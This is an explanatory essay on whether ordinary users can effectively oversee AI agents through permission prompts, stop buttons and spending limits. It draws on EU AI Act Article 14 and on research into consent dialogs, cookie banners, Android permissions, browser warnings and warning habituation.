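# Can people oversee AI agents that act for them when the controls are unfamiliar?

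## What overseeing an agent requires of its user

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending email or buying something, towards a goal a user has given it. A chatbot, by contrast, might draft a message but leave the user to send it. People use the word "agent" loosely, as the European Commission notes in its answers to questions about the EU's AI Act, but most agree that an agent takes in information from its surroundings and then does something that may change them. Agents now handle mail, money and files for people who have little practice supervising software. The control interface (whatever lets a user limit, approve, watch, stop or undo what an agent does) is often new to them.

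### From an instruction to a tool call

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a ride to the airport for a flight at 9:40 tomorrow. The language model at the centre of the agent produces only text, so it can't check a calendar or contact a taxi company directly. The software around the model gives it the user's message and a list of tools for searching the mail, looking up travel times and booking a ride. Each entry has a name, a short description and the details the tool needs. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in those details. The call to book the ride specifies a pickup from home at 6:50, a drop-off at Terminal 2, a standard car and payment by the saved card. The software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes another call or reports to the user. Even this errand may take five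 or six calls, of which only one or two spend money or share information with anyone.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. Without a standard, developers have to build a separate connection for every pairing of agent and service. With the protocol, a taxi company can run one small program that lists its tools in an agreed format, and any agent that follows the standard can read the list and send calls. A user can therefore give an agent several new abilities with a few clicks. Connecting a mail account, for example, may let the agent read, send and delete mail. The protocol sets the format of the calls, but the agent's maker decides which calls the user sees and how they are worded.

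The user can act at several points between requesting the car and its arrival. They can set a spending limit before the agent starts, correct its plan if 6:50 is too late, and answer a permission prompt (a request to allow or deny one action) before the booking goes out. They can also watch and press stop, or cancel the ride afterwards. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues against treating a "human in the loop" as a safeguard that a system simply has or lacks, because these positions differ in what the person sees and how much time and effort they take. The exchange is "notification rather than control" if the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible.

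A mistaken ride booking is easy to undo, since cancelling usually costs a fee at worst. Mistakes in tidying an inbox can be harder to undo. Asked to "tidy my inbox", the model may call a tool that archives old messages, which the user can quickly reverse, or one that deletes them permanently, and both fit the request.

### Four forms of oversight

The best description of how people use these chances comes from a group with far more practice than the ordinary customer. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. They found four forms of oversight:

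- **Limits set in advance.** Developers configure the agent before giving it a task. One kept a "deny list" of things it must never delete; another had never touched the default settings.
- **Joint planning.** Developer and agent draft a plan together, often cutting the task into small pieces so that each result is easy to check.
- **Live monitoring.** The developer follows the agent's log or written reasoning and steps in when something goes wrong.
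- **Review afterwards.** The developer inspects and tests the finished work and sends it back for repair.

Participants rarely monitored the agent while it ran. Most never set out to read its reasoning, and those who looked tended to glance at it or react to indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Steering a running agent also worked poorly. One developer couldn't get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instruction and started again. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards took up most of the conversation. This was laborious because developers understood code they had not written only superficially and felt they had to reread everything after each repair.

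Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that the before, during and after pattern comes partly from their interview questions, and 12 of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own employer. The pattern is still a good description of when oversight can happen, but it is less useful as a guide to what an ordinary user can do. Review afterwards suits code because a developer can test and discard it before anyone depends on it, whereas an email to the wrong person has already been sent by the time the user reviews it.

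That is one reason for users to put more of their effort in before the agent acts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to agents, whether in real time or afterwards, has structural limits as a form of oversight, but that people can still influence an agent by shaping the conditions under which it acts. This seems right for actions that are fast or irreversible. But the limits the developers set in advance depended on failures they had met before or could imagine. Someone in their first week with an agent has met none, and may not think to forbid permanent deletion until it has happened.

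### A chain of five conditions

Laws and guidelines often call for "meaningful" human oversight. For oversight of a single bad action to be meaningful, five things have to happen, each depending on the ones before it. The interface has to show the action to the user. The user has to notice it, understand it, and judge it against what they wanted. Their refusal then has to take effect in time.

The chance of stopping a bad action in this way is a product of conditional probabilities, where the upright bar means "given that":

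P(stopped) = P(shown) × P(noticed | shown) × P(understood | shown and noticed) × P(judged unwanted | shown, noticed and understood) × P(refusal works in time | all of these)

In an invented case where each of the five factors is 0.9, their product is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so roughly four in ten bad actions get through even though no single step looks weak. If the user understands only one prompt in five and the other factors stay at 0.9, the product falls to about 0.13. Making the prompt impossible to miss would raise it to only 0.15, whereas doubling the share of prompts the user understands would raise it to 0.26. A designer who improves whichever step is easiest to improve can therefore achieve very little.

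In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied software practitioners' permission decisions through 18 interviews and a survey of 115 people. They point out that a developer facing a prompt must assess both what the operation will do and whether it belongs to the task. A user must make the same two checks on the airport booking. The consequences of charging €60 to a card are clear, but the charge is still wrong if the user has already arranged a lift with a neighbour.

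Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Otherwise, a user who denies one taxi booking may find the agent trying another company. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that emergency switches and rollbacks may not always work on agents, some of which act at superhuman speed or take irreversible steps. Some users of commercial agents have already been unable to stop one in time. The last condition is easier to meet when an action is reversible, since a refusal an hour later still works.

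The factors also affect one another, which is why the formula needs conditional probabilities. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people with little knowledge of writing assistants write a cover letter with one that sometimes made ungrammatical suggestions. Half saw a video on how to use it; the others also learned how it works. The better-informed group understood the system better and found it easier to use, but their letters had more grammatical errors. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have led people to trust it too much. A writing assistant is not an agent, and spotting a misspelling is different from judging a purchase, but the result suggests that an explanation which improves one factor may worsen another.

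### How philosophers and lawmakers describe the same task

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at a similar list by asking what a person needs in order to reduce risk, which they consider the main purpose of oversight. The person needs causal power (they can really change what the system does or its effects), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and the remedies), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it through) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). A stop button that does nothing is a "pseudo-option" and gives the person no causal power. On their account, someone with the first three is morally responsible for the outcome, and adding the fourth makes the oversight effective.

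Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, turns similar ideas into duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Paragraph 4 of the article lists what those people must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Condition in the chain | Sterz and colleagues | Article 14(4) |
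|---|---|---|
| The interface shows the action | Epistemic access | (a) monitor the system's operation |
| The user notices it | Epistemic access, self-control | (a) detect anomalies; (b) stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system |
| The user understands it | Epistemic access | (a) understand capacities and limitations; (c) interpret the output correctly |
| The user judges it against their wishes | Epistemic access, fitting intentions | No direct counterpart |
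| Refusal takes effect in time | Causal power, self-control | (d) disregard, override or reverse the output; (e) halt the system in a safe state |

The account by Sterz and colleagues doesn't fully fit ordinary users, for two reasons. First, it concerns a person with an assigned role, and it includes a warning about role conflicts when an overseer also relies on the system for their own work. The private user of an agent is always in that position, as both its supervisor and the customer who wants the ride booked. Second, Sterz and colleagues assume some basic knowledge, including what a stop button is and how to operate a computer at a consumer's level. That is reasonable for a trained factory operator, but tests of a new kind of agent also need to check whether users know what "stop" will stop.

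Article 14 probably doesn't cover booking the airport ride, because it applies only to high-risk systems. INNOQ's *Annex III* page summarises eight areas of high-risk use, including employment, law enforcement and essential services such as credit scoring, but not booking taxis or sorting mail. An all-purpose agent may be harder to classify than the errand. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft treats a system's intended purpose as fundamental and singles out general-purpose systems whose makers have not clearly excluded high-risk uses.

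The fourth paragraph of Article 14 also refers to people to whom a "deployer" has assigned oversight. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines that term to exclude anyone who uses an AI system in a personal, non-professional activity, so the paragraph does not cover someone who uses an agent for their own errands.

Article 14 also does not apply yet, even to the systems it covers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the article's start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that fall under the product laws in Annex I. Older guides still give August 2026 for the Annex III uses.

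### Unfamiliar and falsely familiar controls

A control is unfamiliar when its appearance, the thing it controls or the task it requires is new to the user. These are separate problems, and a designer who fixes one may not fix the others.

Unfamiliar controls cause the least difficulty when only their appearance is new. If the agent's spending limit is a slider in an odd corner of the screen, the user has to find it but already knows what a spending limit does. A few minutes of use may be enough to learn it.

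A new kind of object is harder, because the buttons can be clear even when the thing they control is not. "Allow" and "Deny" need no explanation, but a prompt about whether the agent may run a command, or give a taxi company's server access to the calendar, requires a judgement that the user may never have had to make. The difficulty is in the understanding and judging steps of the chain, so making the buttons larger does not help.

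The user's role can also be new. Someone who has always booked their own rides has experience with booking, but supervising an agent that does it means deciding how much to delegate, when to check on the agent and when to interrupt it. Even the experienced developers were unsure how much instruction an agent needs.

A falsely familiar control looks like one the user knows but does something different. The stop button in a chatbot ends a piece of writing, and nothing has happened outside the conversation. On an agent, the same square icon may prevent the next tool call but leave in place a booking the agent has already made. An "Allow" box may resemble a phone's request to use the camera but authorise a whole series of purchases. Users faced with an unfamiliar control may notice that they don't understand it, and slow down or ask. A falsely familiar one gives them no reason to, and it encourages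 habits learned from the original, such as dismissing repeated prompts unread. Borrowing a well-known design can give users less to learn, but it may also lead them to misunderstand what the control does.

### How to read block and approval rates

Experiments on agent controls usually report a block rate, the share of dangerous or overreaching actions that the user or the system stops. An action is overreaching if it goes beyond the task the user gave. The block rate is close to meaningless on its own, because a user who refuses everything gets a perfect score but no help from the agent. Milder oversight has drawbacks too. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that oversight can undermine the main value of an agent, its ability to work without its user. Experiments should therefore also report the share of wanted actions let through.

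The approval rate, the share of permission prompts that the user allows, misleads in another way. The four invented users below each face 100 prompts, ten of which concern overreaches.

| Invented user | Overreaches blocked, of 10 | Wanted actions let through, of 90 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Refuses whenever in doubt | 8 | 45 | 47% |
| Reads and judges fairly well | 6 | 86 | 90% |
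| Allows nine in ten at random | 1 | 81 | 90% |

The last two users have the same approval rate as a flawless supervisor, who would block all ten overreaches and allow the other 90 actions. A high approval rate can result from careless clicking or from an agent that mostly behaves well, and distinguishing the two requires separating wanted actions from unwanted ones. Salerno and colleagues also warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue, so it doesn't show what the user wants.

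A block rate also depends on whether it is measured against prompts or overreaches. If an agent asks about only half of its overreaches and the user refuses eight in ten of those requests, the user blocks 80% of the prompts but 40% of the overreaches. The difference comes entirely from the first condition of the chain, that the agent asks, and the user cannot see this difference.

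## Consent dialogs: when a familiar look produces unread agreement

People who have never supervised an agent have already answered many permission requests. They see requests to accept a licence when they install software, and to accept cookies (small files that let a site or advertiser recognise a returning visitor) when they browse the web. An agent's permission prompt can use the same box with the same two buttons, so research on the older dialogs is a good place to look for the effects of false familiarity. That research includes two field experiments with about 80,000 people each.

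### A dialog that looked like a licence

Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed a consent dialog to 80,000 users of AN.ON, a tool for browsing the web anonymously. They tested twelve versions of the dialog, independently varying three features (a 2 × 2 × 3 design), including how politely it asked and whether its button labels presented the decision as voluntary. These users had gone out of their way to protect their privacy, so careless agreement among them is more striking than it would be among online shoppers.

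Politeness and voluntary-sounding buttons both lowered consent. The effect of politeness was surprising because it contradicted earlier findings in social psychology. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that users were so used to end-user licence agreements (EULAs), the contracts that many programs display before installing, that the more a dialog resembled one, the more blindly they accepted it. A polite request with a real choice doesn't look much like a EULA, so more people may have stopped to think, and some of them declined.

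Böhme and Köpsell also think that politeness had a small positive effect, which the larger negative one hid. A simple model shows how both can be true. Let *h* be the share of users who answer by habit, *a* the share of those who accept, and *b* the share of the more careful users who accept:

P(consent) = h × a + (1 − h) × b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of users answer a consent dialog by habit and 95% of them accept, while the rest read it carefully and only 30% of them accept. Overall consent is then 69%. Politer wording raises acceptance among careful users to 34%, but overall consent falls to 64.5% because the unusual wording also cuts the share of users who answer by habit to 50%.

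Böhme and Köpsell used response times and whether people opened the online help to tell the two kinds of user apart. Sauro, in *Do Users Read License Agreements?*, quotes their finding that "more than 50% of the users take less than 8 seconds", too little time to read the whole notice. Sauro also examined the logs of about 2,500 people installing consumer software. They spent a median of six seconds on the licence page, and he estimates that at most 8% read the agreement in full, assuming that this takes at least two minutes. So people do click through real licences, as Böhme and Köpsell's explanation requires.

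### Habit, or a reasonable belief about the buttons?

Because the experiment varied the dialog, it is good evidence that presentation affects consent. It is weaker evidence that habit explains the effect, because it did not vary users' past exposure to licence agreements. Böhme and Köpsell write that the habit is "presumably" due to EULAs.

Another possible explanation is that users see a licence-like dialog and conclude that the program won't run unless they accept. As Sauro points out, that is true of real licences, so these users understand the convention and are wrong only about this dialog. If so, buttons that make refusal sound possible would lower consent by correcting the mistake. Response speed can't show which explanation is right, because users who believe they have no choice also have no reason to linger.

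Some website visitors hold the same belief. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed just over 100 people about cookie notices and found that a common reason for consenting was that people assumed they couldn't access the site otherwise.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If people have stopped looking, a designer has to break the routine, and clearer wording alone will achieve little. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) showed people the same dialog many times before changing a crucial field. People were two to three times more likely to notice the change when the design held back the risky button. If people look but believe they can't refuse, a plain label such as "Continue without sharing" may be enough. Both probably happened among the 80,000, but the experiment can't show in what proportions.

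### Cookie banners and the easiest button

Cookie banners are a second test, in which users are supposed to have a real choice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and it rules out pre-ticked boxes.

For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) collected the consent pop-ups on 680 of the 10,000 most visited websites in the UK. They checked for three minimum conditions based on European law: an explicit act of consent, no pre-ticked boxes, and a way to reject everything that took no more clicks than accepting everything. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three, and half had no "reject all" button anywhere. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. On sites that also described these companies, the descriptions averaged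 about 8,000 words, or 32 minutes of reading.

To measure how much such designs matter, Utz and colleagues varied the cookie notice on a German online shop for 82,890 visitors between November 2018 and March 2019. One experiment changed the notice's position (14,135 visitors), another the number of choices and the nudging towards consent (36,530), and a third the wording (32,225). Visitors responded most to notices at the lower left and least to bars along the top. They were more likely to accept tracking when given a simple yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately.

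Preselecting the options raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%, according to Nouwens and colleagues' summary of the experiment. Both figures mostly reflect where people end up if they do as little as possible, and neither can be the share of visitors who wanted tracking. The shop's notices didn't block the page, so ignoring them took the least effort.

The timings reported by Utz and colleagues also weaken the idea that a quick answer signals a particular kind of mistake. Visitors shown a yes-or-no notice took a median of four seconds, whether or not its design nudged them towards consent. Those who chose by category, without nudging, took a median of eight. The means were much higher, at 15.4 seconds for the neutral yes-or-no notice, because a minority took far longer. These visitors may have read the notice, but the median doesn't reflect how long they took.

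In their second study, Nouwens and colleagues had 40 people use a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited in daily life. Each person answered 32 pop-ups, four for each of eight designs. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. People never went beyond that page in 93.1% of cases, and the researchers conclude that anything hidden behind a click "might as well not exist".

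All 40 participants lived in the United States, and only four had lived in the EU in the previous five years, so most had little experience with European cookie banners. They had surely seen other dialogs, though, and the researchers explained the pop-ups to them by email. Their behaviour suggests that being unfamiliar with a banner doesn't protect people from a one-sided design. The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, but it's hard to see why that would make people rely more on the first page.

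More detailed choices on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. This seems to be largely because they gave people another easy way to refuse. People accepted a specific selection of purposes or companies in only 17 of the 1,280 answers, while in 103 they pressed the submit button with every switch still off.

A prominent button can also override the choices a user has just made. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems*, Machuletz and Böhme (2020) studied a cookie dialog with a highlighted "select all" button that accepts every purpose, whatever boxes the user has ticked. Someone used to ordinary forms could tick one box, press the highlighted button and agree to everything. In a classroom experiment with 150 students in two countries, those who saw the button accepted more purposes than the control group, remembered their choice less accurately, and regretted it more often after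 being reminded of it. Listing three purposes instead of one made no significant difference.

The regret is some of the best evidence here that the design led people away from what they wanted. Acceptance alone can't establish that. When Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) randomised the cookie banners people saw while browsing, users accepted all cookies more than half the time even without manipulative design. Some of them may not have minded tracking, or may have cared more about getting to the page.

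Farronato and colleagues also found that many users dismissed a banner without choosing anything, so the website's default applied. They also surveyed users and found considerable confusion about what those defaults were. They estimate that letting users decide once for the whole browser would benefit them more than improving the banners, because users would no longer spend time on repeated decisions. This supports moving the decision to the browser, since even an excellent banner interrupts someone who came to the page for another reason.

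### Feeling in control

In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021) tested whether people's feeling of being in charge of a consent dialog matches what its design does. They asked 228 people to judge the appearance of eight news websites, each of which opened with a cookie request. The requests covered every combination of three nudges: a preselected "Agree", a coloured "Agree" button, and a "Manage options" button in place of "Do Not Agree". The text mentioned no benefit of agreeing, yet most people agreed to every request, whichever nudges it contained.

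Participants felt little control, averaging 32 on a scale from 0 to 100, and reported even less deliberation, at 21. Hiding the refusal behind "Manage options" made them feel slightly more in control, contrary to the researchers' prediction. A second experiment with 255 people reversed the nudges to favour refusal. Preselection and obstruction now moved people towards protecting their privacy, but the results for felt control stayed the same.

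One possible reason is that an extra menu looks like a set of controls, no matter which choice it hides. However, participants rated their control afterwards from screenshots, so their ratings may differ from how they felt when they clicked.

Eye-tracking gives a similar result for longer texts. Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, gave 48 students a social media privacy policy of about 2,000 words in one of three layouts. Students given collapsible sections reported the strongest sense of control, but their reading was the most fragmented, and they often skipped and jumped around. They understood the policy no better than the others. The three groups believed they had read about equally carefully, although their eye movements differed considerably.

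A misleading feeling of control can change what people do. In *Misplaced Confidences*, Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein (2013) found that people with more control over the release of their personal information were willing to disclose more of it, even when the risk from other people's access to it had grown. This suggests that users' satisfaction with a control interface is a poor measure of its safety, and that a reassuring settings panel could even lead them to hand over more than they otherwise would.

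### Slowing people down and testing them

If people agree without understanding, a designer could require understanding first. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tried this with 293 parents of children aged three to eight. The parents imagined that their child wanted to use a learning app, scrolled through its privacy policy and answered six questions about it. Five correct answers counted as a pass. Six designs presented the same policy:

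| Design | Added to the policy text | After a failed quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Nothing | Parent could still consent |
| Highlighted | Highlights on key statements | Parent could still consent |
| Sectioned | Highlights; six pages, at least 5 seconds on each | Parent could still consent |
| Explained | Highlights and plain-language notes | Review and retake; no consent after a second failure |
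| Sectioned and explained | Highlights and notes; six pages, at least 5 seconds on each | Review and retake; no consent after a second failure |
| Slide recap | Seven simple slides after the policy, at least 5 seconds on each | Review and retake; no consent after a second failure |

The slide recap did best on the first attempt, but only 41.7% of the parents who saw it passed. Most got two or more questions wrong, even though they had seen the key terms twice and spent at least 35 seconds on the slides alone. The sectioned version came second. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither was significantly better than plain text. Slowing readers down may help a little, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

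A second attempt at the quiz looks more promising, since 66.4% of those who retook it improved their score. Scores improved most with the version that combined sections and explanations. However, these parents knew which questions they had missed, so they could reread only the relevant parts or rule out their first answers. They could also improve their score and still not pass.

In the three designs without a gate, 97.3% of the parents who failed the quiz went on to consent. They had just seen which of their answers were wrong, together with the correct ones, so some may have understood the terms by the time they consented and found them acceptable. The decision was also hypothetical, so no child's data was at stake. The figure is strong evidence that failing a test doesn't make people hesitate, but weaker evidence that these parents would have refused if they had understood the policy from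 the start.

A gate guarantees that whoever consents has passed the test, but it shuts out people who want the service and can't pass. For agents, a gate might be justified once, before someone connects a mail account that the agent can empty, but it would be absurd before each of the five or six tool calls in an airport booking.

### From banners to agent prompts

The layout findings are the safest to apply to agents because they depend little on what the dialog is about. An agent that shows "Allow" on the first screen but puts refusal behind "More options" will probably get more approvals, whatever it is asking to do. Confusion over defaults matters even more. Closing a cookie banner unanswered may lead to a few unwanted advertisements, but someone who closes an agent's prompt about a 6:50 car needs to know whether they have booked it.

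Agent makers are also affected by other companies' dialogs. In *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, Böhme (2011) treats attention as a scarce resource and argues that every unnecessary request leaves less of it for everything else that needs it. If he is right, users can leave a carefully worded permission prompt unread because other companies have shown them so many pointless pop-ups.

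The acceptance rates for cookie banners don't apply to an agent's prompts. People may read an agent's prompt more carefully because it concerns an action under way, such as a €60 charge that will appear on tomorrow's statement, whereas the consequences of accepting cookies are distant and mostly invisible. But they may also feel more pressure to approve it, because refusing stops an errand they asked for, while visitors who refuse cookies can usually still use the page. Studies of banners can't show which effect is stronger.

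Banners also repeat nearly the same question. Reading the company descriptions on a single site can take half an hour, so always pressing the same button is a fairly sensible way to save time. The repetition also explains why one decision for the whole browser works so well. An agent's requests vary more. A user can set a €100 spending limit once, but no general setting can account for a neighbour's offer of a lift to the airport. Someone who approves every request may have no problems for weeks and then approve the permanent deletion of their mail.

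Researchers can't know in advance which cookie choice is correct. They can record acceptance, recall and regret, but they can't count how many dangerous requests people caught. With an agent, they can plant an action that clearly exceeds the task and see whether the user stops it.

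## Phone permissions, browser warnings and privacy settings

A phone permission is more like an AI agent's request for approval than a cookie banner is, because saying yes lets software read messages, make calls or spend money. Researchers can also check whether people understand what they have agreed to, because what a permission allows, such as sending texts, is a matter of fact. Phone permissions, browser security warnings and social network privacy settings were all once new to millions of people, and some of the research shows how much practice helped.

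### The list before the download

Early Android phones showed an app's permissions once, on the last page before installation, and users could accept the whole list or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed another 25 in person.

People tend to exaggerate how careful they are, so the interviews included a test. Participants installed a coupon app on their own phones while describing what they were doing, and the researchers then asked what had been on the page they had just left. Of the 24 whose attention the researchers could assess, only four had looked at the permissions. Ten hadn't looked but knew that the page listed them, and ten didn't know the list existed. In the survey, the share who looked was almost the same, at 17.5%.

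Two of the ten people who had never noticed the list remembered a page of legal terms, which they never read. Böhme and Köpsell could only presume that their users had mistaken a consent dialog for a licence, but these two people described making that mistake.

The survey asked each person what three permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people got all three right, and the average score was 21%. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong ones, but 53% of answers contained at least one correct option. Many people therefore had a rough idea of what the permissions allowed, but they could still be badly wrong about money. The permission to call phone numbers appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card, nearly as many as the 35% who knew it could make calls.

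Knowing the app didn't help much. Interviewees who explained the permissions of an app they already used got 39% of them right on average. When asked whether that app could send texts without their knowledge, 9 of 25 answered correctly, no better than guessing. The question is hard because the user has to know that Android has a separate permission for sending texts and notice that it is missing from the list. Users of agents face the same difficulty, because they can't tell from "Can read your calendar" whether the agent can also send mail.

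The survey found no correlation between people's scores and how long they had owned an Android phone. Three of the ten interviewees who knew about the list but ignored it said they used to look at it but had stopped. Felt and colleagues compared different people at one time, so they can't rule out that some individuals learned. But it's hard to see how they would have learned, since an app with too many permissions usually works as well as any other.

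Five of the 25 interviewees sometimes looked at permissions and could explain at least 70% of them. The researchers suggest that such a minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, and six interviewees had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. That works for apps because thousands of people install the same one, but a stranger's review can't help a user decide whether they still need tomorrow's 6:50 car.

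### Asking at the moment of use

One remedy is for the phone to ask for permission when an app tries to access the data, so that the user can see what the data is for. iPhones already did this the first time an app requested someone's location, contacts or photos, and Android later adopted a similar approach.

In *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues tested how well asking for permission at the moment of use fits what apps do. They gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their main phones for a week, and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% of the requests came from apps that gave the user no sign they were running, mostly while the screen was off, so for most requests there was no moment of use at which to ask.

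At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots of what they had been doing when an app requested something sensitive. The researchers told them what the app had accessed and asked whether they would have prevented it. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request, and the group as a whole would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests it reviewed. They objected to 43% of requests from apps in the background, compared with 29% from apps they were using.

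In just over half of these refusals, the participant thought the data had nothing to do with the app's purpose. One didn't see why an alarm clock needed to know where they were. A developer makes the same check when asking whether an agent's action belongs to the task. The check seems to need little technical knowledge, but it does need some, because an app may have a good reason that its user can't guess. Wijesekera and colleagues acknowledge that better explanations might have made people more permissive.

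I read the 35% as the share of access that people disliked once they knew about it, not as a forecast of how often they would refuse a real prompt, especially in a hurry. The researchers had planned to ask during the week but feared that this would alert participants to the study's interest in privacy, so they asked afterwards. Refusing at that point had no consequences, whereas refusing a live request can stop an app from working.

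Apps also request access too often for people to approve each request. They made 5,111 requests a day per person, or one every 17 seconds, even counting only those that exposed someone's location, texts or browsing history, or sent a text. Asking only the first time avoids this problem, but a person who lets a map app see their location may not realise that it can still do so when the screen is off. An agent's "always allow" button has the same weakness if permission to charge a card for one taxi also covers later errands.

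Wijesekera and colleagues suggest predicting which requests would bother a particular user. Given one request a participant wanted to block and one they would allow, the model correctly identified the one to block about 70% of the time with the screen on and 80% with it off. *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes asking users again only when the circumstances of a request have changed.

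### Warnings that most people obeyed

Browser warnings interrupt people far less often, and people take them more seriously. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) used usage reports from Chrome and Firefox to measure how people responded to 25.4 million warnings. Malware warnings are for sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings are for sites that imitate others to steal passwords. SSL warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that an encrypted connection is safe from eavesdroppers. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through to reach the site.

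| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies had found worse results, with most participants ignoring SSL warnings. In one of them, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Experiments on agents can have the same problem when the money and mail involved aren't the participant's own.

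Clicking through a browser warning is sometimes reasonable. Malware and phishing warnings are almost always right, but a badly configured website can trigger an SSL warning when there is no attack. Chrome's 70.2% clickthrough rate for SSL warnings therefore includes both careless and sensible decisions, as does the rate at which people approve an agent's requests.

Some of the gap between the browsers also arises because Firefox by default saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who turns back from one site but visits another nine times despite the warning. This behaviour would give a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

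Chrome's most common SSL error, a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, caused 56% of its SSL warnings. Users clicked through these warnings faster than those for expired certificates, and more often (81.8% against 57.4%). Akhawe and Felt see this as a sign of warning fatigue. They also suggest that the rates may differ because an expired certificate surprises people when the site used to work, whereas a site with an unrecognised issuer produces the same warning every time.

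Technical skill didn't reliably make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. They may have been overconfident or curious about the blocked site. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, so operating system is at best a crude guide to how someone will respond.

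### Obeying a warning without understanding it

Google's researchers then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues replaced its technical wording with a short message warning that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information. They also made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for proceeding until the user clicked "Advanced".

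A field experiment tested new wording for a browser warning with and without a new design. With the old warning, 30.9% of users turned back. The new wording alone raised this only to 32.1%, but the new wording and design together raised it to 58.3%. After Google released the new version to everyone, the share of users who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

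Understanding improved much less. The researchers showed survey respondents the text of different warnings and asked whether ignoring one while checking email might lead to malware on their computer or a hacker reading their email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% with the old text to 49.2% with the new, so about half of those who read the new text still misunderstood the danger. Random guessing would have done about as well. Because the survey used a plain layout and different people from the field experiment, it can't show whether those who turned back in the experiment understood more than those who went on.

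The chain of five conditions assumes that a refusal follows from the user's own judgement, but Chrome's redesign got more refusals largely by making Google's recommendation easier to follow. That is reasonable for a browser warning, because leaving a website usually does the user little harm and the designer knows which choice is safer. An agent's maker often doesn't know which choice is better, because only the user knows, for example, whether they still want the taxi.

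Suppose a similar redesign of an agent's prompts raised refusals from 31% to 58%, for overreaches and wanted actions alike. If ten out of 100 prompts were for overreaches, users would block about six of them instead of three, but they would also refuse 52 of the 90 wanted actions instead of 28. Felt and colleagues couldn't make this calculation for Chrome because their data didn't distinguish real attacks from false alarms. Steering people towards refusal makes most sense for rare actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as permanently emptying a mailbox.

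### What repetition does to attention

The new Chrome warning may have stayed effective partly because most users saw no more than one SSL warning a month. An agent can ask for permission several times in one errand, so there is much more opportunity for habituation, in which people pay less attention to a signal after seeing it repeatedly.

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow, to study how people respond to repeated warnings. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repetition. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

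Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied 15 people in a scanner that also tracked their eyes, once a day for five days. Some warnings always looked the same, while others gained a symbol, a red background or a jiggling or zooming movement. On average, people's eyes rested on 9.1 points of an image on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention only partly recovered overnight. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly but recovered no better. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, also report that changing warnings had an advantage throughout the five days, but the same five researchers wrote both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

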